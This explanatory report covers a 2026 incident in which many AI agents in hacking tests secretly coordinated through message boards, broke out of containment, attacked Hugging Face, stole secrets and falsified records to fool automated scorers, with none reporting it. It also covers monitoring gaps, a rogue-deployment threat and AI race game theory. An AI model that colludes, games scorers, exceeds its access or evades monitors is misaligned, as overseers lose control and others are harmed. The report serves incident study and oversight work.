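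A member of the group might also reveal the coordination. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the July investigators, the podcaster Dwarkesh says he had expected any conspiracy among AI systems to collapse once one of them told a person. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would is about 1 in 170,000. Yet the investigators found no agent that told anyone. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices weren't independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model, especially copies that had come to the board looking for a way to cheat.

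### How coordination hides ability

Most tests measure one agent at a time, and a group can be far more capable than those results suggest. Suppose an attack requires three separate flaws, and each agent has a 5% chance of finding each flaw in the time available. One agent will find all three about once in 8,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs 100 agents separately has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them succeed. If the same 100 agents pool their discoveries, they will find all three flaws 98% of the time. Copies of one model tend to look in the same places, so the real gain would be smaller, but an evaluator who tests agents separately could still miss it completely.

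Dividing the work also leaves each agent's record incomplete. During the July attack, some agents copied Hugging Face's secret keys to public pages, and others downloaded and decrypted them. Another agent read files of stolen results without accessing the servers they came from. Someone who reviewed only that agent's record would miss much of the attack.

The combined record can be too long for people to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

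The July agents also tried to falsify their records. At least a fifth of the agents investigators studied showed clear interest in doing so. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. However, one agent wrote a harmless-looking description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and this could have misled the company's staff.

The two reports on the incident seem to differ on how far this falsification got. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. But the investigators found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The steps that set up the fakes were still visible.

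### What people noticed in 2026

The table sets the agents' actions beside what people knew at the time. Most of it comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note in the software store asking for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Agents used the store to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
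| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool detected a network scan, and responders traced it to agents using a message board |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashed the store | Responders found the break-in and replaced the store |
| July 7–8 | Agents built new message boards | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut them out |
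| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face logins among the agents' files |
| July 21 | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
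| August 5 | | OpenAI described the message boards at a security conference |
| August 26 | | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

Overseers missed the clearest warning on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The late May sighting also led to no effective action. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator and a good deal of tampering, but the leaders of incident response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or understand why it mattered.

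OpenAI treated the July break-in as a security fault and repaired it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI then believed it had solved the problem, but agents rebuilt the board two days later by a different method. The repair had closed one route but had not changed the agents' inclination to look for others.

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from side effects: a network scan, a crashed service and odd requests. None came from software that read what the agents wrote, although OpenAI's training records already contained evidence of unauthorised communication. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the overall rate of such communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its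 monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because about 60 hours passed between the first message on the main July board and the first leak from Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on June 27 didn't. OpenAI's new rule is to pause an activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

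Detection on July 19 also depended on timing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Agents trying to hide from people might have looked for those credentials first.

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, with the help of AI software that sorts through security data. It recorded over 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But it could not tell which model the agents ran on, and it assumed in its disclosure that an ordinary attacker was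 using an unusual tool. Only OpenAI had records that could show nobody had ordered the attack.

The public learned about the coordination later still. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models trying to steal test answers but did not mention that agents had worked together. The most common motive later turned out to be learning about the scorer. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's August report still left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents.

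The investigators badly underestimated the incident at first. Cotra told Dwarkesh that the investigators had expected perhaps three models to be involved. Until their third visit, they didn't know whether the agents' holds and vetoes had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. If they had not checked how much of the activity their first set of records covered, they might never have discovered the agents' main projects.

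### Ten thousand agents on a mathematics problem

Coordination revealed ability much more directly in September 2026, when OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents proved that a smoothly pushed fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

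OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers divided agents into groups that could communicate internally and gave them different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout.

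The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, nearly 40 times as many as the investigators found on the main July board. Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, could verify the proof, so nobody had to read the messages to find out whether the agents had succeeded. Writing the proof in a form that Lean could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Overseers of the July agents had no such test and had to work out what that group could do from the messages and the damage.

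The proof shows what the whole system could do, but not how much the agents gained from working together. They ran on a new model that was much more capable than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published no comparison with agents working separately. Credit is also disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using a similar approach on the related problem, and that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the result would overstate what the agents could have found without that data.

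OpenAI had to run the group of agents to find out what it could do. It began the project on September 1 because of rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and the solution to the easier one surprised its researchers. An outside evaluator would struggle to repeat the experiment, since OpenAI put the cost to a customer at $15 million.

### Tests for groups

The July hacking test was supposed to measure individual agents. Once agents could exchange methods and answers, an agent's score no longer showed what it could do alone, and the test did not score the group.

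Developers have started to test groups of agents directly. Anthropic's August experiments covered teamwork, trust and conflict. That month, OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations of how agents interact, and to train agents to better resist messages from unverified sources. It also promised to test models that it uses only internally, which matters because an internal model did most of the damage in July. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify how large the groups will be or what result would delay a release. OpenAI is also developing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, including when agents coordinate without authorisation.

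Testing whether overseers would notice agents coordinating is a separate problem. METR has begun working with developers on tests in which its staff try to get bad behaviour past a company's monitors. To test for coordination, staff could split an attack among several records that each look fairly harmless, then check whether the monitor connects them.

### Was July a warning shot?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot and reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent a repeat. Cotra thinks the attack may be the clearest warning about loss of control that people ever get. The July agents were capable enough to do alarming things but made almost no effort to hide them from people. Future agents may pay more attention to human observers, perhaps because developers use more human judgement in training,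 or they may reason in a form that people can't read.

Cotra's main concern is a rogue deployment, in which agents secretly keep themselves running on a company's computers. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of this within six months of the August reports. Outsiders might never hear of it. They learned about the July incident because the agents attacked another company, which the agents didn't need to do. Cotra says no standard system exists for tracking and reporting such incidents.

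OpenAI puts more weight on the unusual conditions: impossible tasks, very persistent models, messages from other agents and missing safeguards. It found that the automatic review in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This finding is reassuring about released products but less so about research, where developers test their newest models first and with some safeguards off.

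Other critics mainly blame poor containment, and ask why OpenAI didn't use machines with no outside connection. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could all reach a store that was connected to it. Removing that route would probably have prevented the attack, though many useful agents need some outside connection. Poor containment also explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them took part once they had.

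More warnings may follow the one in July. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and outside researchers found the German wiki. Some people expect so many incidents that the public will tire of them, or will treat them as ordinary hacking and demand only better cybersecurity. Cotra, however, predicts that later warnings will be less clear. The wiki and GitHub cases can't test that prediction because they happened before or during July, when agents were still leaving notes in public.

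### What later models might learn from the publicity

If developers train later models on accounts of what happened in July, as Anderson expects, those models will have a detailed example of successful coordination, including the kinds of shared software the agents used and how people caught them. Even a model with no special interest in coordinating might learn where other agents are likely to look for messages, so the reports could create a focal point for agents from different developers.

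One proposal is to exclude from training data anything written after April 2026 that discusses the incident or its consequences, since the first known message dates from May. Developers could measure the effect by training a model with and without these accounts and comparing how often each version misbehaves or coordinates without permission. No such comparison has settled the question.

The main objection is that the July agents learned to use improvised channels without the publicity, during training in which agents that did so sometimes earned rewards. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to collaborate through an official tool. Filtering out news reports would achieve little if developers kept rewarding the behaviour. But a model that has already learned it might still get better at it by reading about July, so developers have reason both to filter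 the reports and to stop rewarding the behaviour.

Keeping incidents secret would make them harder for outsiders to investigate and for defenders to learn from. Publishing the accounts but keeping the most detailed ones out of training data would have fewer drawbacks. Developers could also add training examples in which an agent discovers a secret message board and reports it.

### Comparison with the 2020 prediction

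The agents in the July attack had tasks that would soon end, so the attack didn't test Hubinger's prediction that misaligned systems with shared goals would wait. It fits better with Shah's expectation that people would get warnings comparable to a crime.

In July, coordination made a warning more likely because so many agents acting in a hurry were bound to attract attention. A patient group could avoid scanning networks, overloading shared services or making bursts of odd requests. It might still have to communicate, which would give monitors that read agents' messages and reasoning a chance of finding it. Copies that coordinated only by predicting one another would leave no messages.

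## Release sooner or later? Race models and the decisions of July to December 2026

A developer that finds its agents working together against its wishes can hold back its next model until it understands why. But if its rivals don't hold back too, it may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, because one of them will build the next powerful system. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

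### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by cutting its safety precautions, but this makes its AI more dangerous.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ (mu) | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |
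| *s* | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (teams don't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s*. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

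In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This was roughly the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard such an AI would be to build. The researchers find the equilibrium by working out what a team gains from cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon).

1. All teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. A team that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *es*, so the cut gains the team ε*es*/µ.
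3. The team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.
4. The gain equals the cost when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

A team with many rivals has less to lose by being reckless, because it probably wouldn't win anyway. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams take full precautions when there are two of them, but when there are five they choose a safety level of *s* = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

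The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

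The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader with a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Lower enmity reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

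Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and to build trust. They also suggest that teams keep their progress secret in some conditions, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder. Their case for secrecy implies that developers might make the race more dangerous by publishing what their groups of agents can do.

But the model assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting its precautions. OpenAI did not know this when it resumed its hacking tests in July 2026. Knowing more about the danger has a different effect from knowing more about rivals.

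### Careful or fast?

Suppose two developers can each be careful or fast. The first to finish gets a payoff of 1 unless its system causes a disaster, and the other gets 0. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 10% of the time and a fast winner 40%. These numbers are only illustrative.

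If both are careful, each gets 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, on average. If only one is fast, it gets 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the careful one gets 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If both are fast, each gets 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

| 40% risk from a fast winner | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.09, 0.54 |
| **A is fast** | 0.54, 0.09 | 0.30, 0.30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being fast whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both were careful.

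Now suppose a fast winner causes a disaster 60% of the time, because agents that share a model can fail together and overwhelm safeguards meant for one failure at a time. Careful developers still run a 10% risk.

| 60% risk from a fast winner | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.09, 0.36 |
| **A is fast** | 0.36, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The game is now a stag hunt. A developer whose rival is careful gets 0.45 by being careful too and only 0.36 by being fast, so if both are careful, neither gains by switching. Being careful is the better choice for a developer that is more than 55% sure its rival will be careful. With the other numbers unchanged, the game is a stag hunt whenever the fast winner's risk is between 50% and 82%. Above 82%, being careful is better for each developer whatever the other does.

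But developers act on their estimate of the risk. If they test agents one at a time and miss what happens when many fail together, they may still believe the risk is 40%. Both will then go fast, expecting 0.30 each, but they will get 0.20 each, and the probability of disaster will be 60% instead of the 10% they could have had.

It doesn't help much if only one developer learns the truth. The other will still go fast, and against a fast rival the better-informed developer gets 0.20 by going fast and 0.09 by being careful. A developer that discovers a serious danger therefore has a selfish reason to convince its rivals of it. Sharing evidence about danger makes everyone safer in this game, whereas sharing evidence about capability usually makes everyone less safe in the 2013 model. Tests of agent groups produce both kinds of evidence, so a developer might publish how the agents went wrong and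 say less about how well they performed.

Enmity between developers also matters. In the game so far, a rival's success has been worth no more to a developer than a disaster. If a rival's success is worth 0.5 instead, a developer facing a careful rival gets 0.675 by being careful and 0.585 by being fast, even at the original 40% risk. Two developers that would be reasonably content to see each other succeed are therefore already in a stag hunt.

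A promise to be careful isn't enough by itself, so developers need some way to check what the others are doing. In the stag hunt version, a developer that secretly plans to go fast gets 0.36 if its rival is careful and 0.20 if its rival is fast, so it gains by promising to be careful and then going fast. The promise therefore fails the self-signalling test for cheap talk, as it did in Aumann's version of the stag hunt.

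### Compatible systems or one joint system

Even if every developer is careful, their systems may come into conflict once in use. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that making each system do what its developer wants won't prevent this. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to starting one.

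Greater intelligence might not help either, because two able negotiators can have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units of computing power. One has learned that equal shares are fair and won't accept less than 50. The other has learned that shares should match what each side invested and won't accept less than 70. If each refuses to give way so that others won't exploit it, they may fight. Either rule would have worked if both systems had learned it. They could look for a way to choose between the two rules, but each would prefer one that favoured itself. Systems may also disagree about whether a threat is a bluff.

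The Center expects such mismatches mostly between separately trained systems, and compares these systems to people raised in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%.

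Developers may be better placed than their systems to settle which rule to use. They can't tell which rule will eventually favour them, so they have less reason to fight over the choice. Their two main options are to make their systems compatible, for instance by sharing training environments or instructions for high-stakes negotiations, or to build one joint system through a shared project or a merger.

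Compatibility gives a developer some reason to release early. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others will do best by adapting to its system, even if they would have preferred a different one. In a close race, each may commit to a design before seeing the other's, and the designs may be incompatible. With repeated releases, each may hold out for the arrangement it prefers. The Center suggests requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones, but warns that this could make them race to be first and set the terms.

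A joint system removes that race among the partners, and the Center thinks it would be better for the world. Partners would also find it harder to back out. But developers would have to merge teams and govern the result, which is expensive. An agreement on compatible features needs little enforcement, because both sides lose by departing from it. The Center knows of no case where rivals merged their projects purely to solve a coordination problem. The partners in CERN, Concorde and the International Space Station mainly wanted to share costs or skills. The Center therefore tentatively expects compatible systems, except where a few private developers take the stakes very seriously.

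The 2026 experiments complicate the case for a joint system, which would presumably run as many copies of one model. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks, they sabotaged each other, so a joint system would need a way to settle such disputes. A single flaw could also affect every copy. In GT-HarmBench, pairs of different models did worse overall than pairs of copies, which supports the Center's concern about separate development. But the mixed pairs did better in the battle of the sexes, the game closest to a dispute over which fair deal to choose.

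Compatible systems have a different weakness, which is that whatever helps two companies' agents reach honest agreements could also help them fix prices or hide something from their overseers. The developers would therefore want to monitor the communication channel they had created.

### What developers did, and the reasons they gave

Several developers slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, and governments began to discuss doing more. Coordination among agents was only one of the reasons.

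| 2026 | Decision or proposal | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow AI development | AI may soon automate AI research |
| After the July attack | OpenAI paused research work in which models could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI announced that it had slowed the growth of its training | The attack and the hacking ability of its next model |
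| September | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress | AI is speeding up AI research, and agents attacked as a group |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| November | Britain proposed the Manchester Compact | AI may soon improve itself without human direction |

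*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, like a developer in the prisoner's dilemma. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

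The statement doesn't mention agents working together. OpenAI first described the message boards publicly in August, so most signatories could not have known about them. By early September, at least one had made the connection. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the attack as a wake-up call because it showed "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems". He worried that AI systems coordinate better than people and move much faster.

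OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the attack and, separately, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first.

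Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the attack. The company was also delaying Astra's release. The two reasons, improving models and the attack, overlap more than OpenAI's wording suggests. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), at least one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 belonged to the Astra class, though it wasn't the version meant for the public.

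One of OpenAI's measures was a direct response to what the agents had done. Right after the attack, the company stopped advanced models on its research computers from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each project before letting it resume. Some projects had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

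OpenAI's longer-term plan is to secure its research computers, monitor models' reasoning, improve alignment and respond to incidents faster. The company does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself but recognises that it can create risks. Mowshowitz considers the plan useful but thinks OpenAI wrongly treats what happened as mostly an ordinary engineering problem.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Agents that stray outside their authorised tasks could be dangerous in a group, but neither report gives coordination as the reason for shelving the model. OpenAI released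 a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is the clearest case of coordination affecting a developer's position on speed. It gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

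Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and act for long periods, so researchers could make good use of the extra time. Amodei thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

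On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off work on making models more capable. The delay doesn't affect models already available to customers.

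StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. So it wasn't a direct response to agents coordinating, but the two are probably linked indirectly, because in September Amodei had urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

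*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes other Anthropic measures that address different risks. The company is pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI improves AI. It might also give staff time to test how copies of the new model behave together, but Anthropic would have to choose to run those tests.

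Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals to promise the same, which looks odd if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that it thinks a fast developer's risk is high enough to make the game a stag hunt, and OpenAI had already shown some willingness to slow down. Another is that being careful has its own benefits. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good safety practices attract recruits and competitors copy those practices to keep up. In the two-developer game, suppose the people a careful developer attracts cut a fast rival's chance of beating it from 90% to 70%. Even at the original 40% risk, going fast against a careful rival is then worth 0.42, less than the 0.45 from being careful.

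Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade-off, because even the best practices that developers are competing to adopt fall far short of what is needed.

A third explanation is that the delay cost Anthropic little.

### How much time the delays buy

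Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals carried on at full speed. But a delay to one company's training run may barely change when the world gets dangerous AI.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its methods could keep improving.

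The group expects more from waiting periods, which apply again each time a developer finishes a better model. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
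|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These estimates all come from one model, so they don't confirm one another, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the results fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that during each wait, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

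Other critics want much more than a longer wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the second essay. Häggström thinks the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

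The value of a short delay depends partly on its purpose. Two months is very little time to learn how to align a superintelligent system, but it is long enough to test a new model in group experiments like those Anthropic published in August, some of which lasted only a few hours. If the worry is that copies of a new model will misbehave together, even the 14-day wait could be useful.

### Why groups of agents also push developers to go faster

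Coordinated agents are a danger to developers but also one of their most powerful tools. A developer that stops running large groups of agents gives up results like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a rival that keeps running them may pull ahead in AI research as well.

The two-developer game can include this effect. Keep the fast winner's risk at 60%, but suppose large groups of lightly supervised agents raise a fast developer's chance of beating a careful one from 90% to 99%. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 0.396 instead of 0.36, and being careful against a fast rival is worth just 0.009. The game is still a stag hunt, but a developer now has to be 78% sure its rival will be careful, up from 55%. So the danger of coordinated agents failing together makes developers more willing to hold back if others do, but the speed these groups provide makes it worse to hold back alone.

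Developers don't need to release a model to get these benefits. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model, and agents running on another internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Holding back a public release would not have prevented either. Delaying release protects customers and the public from misuse of a model and from its mistakes, but it does little about what the model does inside the company. Pausing internal work that could reach the internet, as OpenAI did, addresses that risk more directly.

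Commercial pressure also favours speed. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* lists a possible public share offering and competition from Anthropic, Chinese companies and developers of open models. These pressures existed before July and would remain even if agents never coordinated again. Because OpenAI slowed down despite them, its pauses are fairly good evidence that the attack and Astra's abilities affected its decisions, though we can't separate the effects of the two from the pauses alone.

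### Promises that others can check

If developers are in something like a stag hunt, they need good reason to believe their rivals will be careful. Several signatories of the July statement made this point in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know others also saw a possible need to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

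Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have much the same access as employees and can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work in a similar way. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for other companies, and had begun working with them by late November. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

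A simple example shows how much an evaluator could help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is careful. That is below the 55% it needs, so it goes fast. Then an evaluator who judges correctly 90% of the time reports that the rival is careful. The evaluator would report this correctly in 36% of cases (90% of 40%) and mistakenly in 6% (10% of 60%). The developer should now be about 86% sure, which is enough even when groups of agents raise the threshold to 78%.

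That calculation assumes the evaluator can observe the relevant activity. An evaluator inside a company can fairly easily confirm that a large training run hasn't started. It is harder to confirm that thousands of internal agents aren't coordinating, since OpenAI's own staff saw message boards in May and June and didn't understand what they meant.

An agreement to slow down also raises problems under competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals to hold back products. Amodei says that some useful forms of cooperation would need government support. He proposes in his second essay that governments be able to block the release and internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over which models qualify, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use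 for AI research.

Limits on American companies alone might not hold for long. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on the July statement that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make matters worse. Amodei also wants talks with China, but considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably unavoidable.

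The British government has proposed one forum for such a deal. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that position to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's stated concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, not agents that coordinate. But if countries had to disclose incidents, developers would learn about attacks like the one in July even when companies would not have published them voluntarily, and could better judge how dangerous it is to go fast. Negotiations will take time, and Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run in January.
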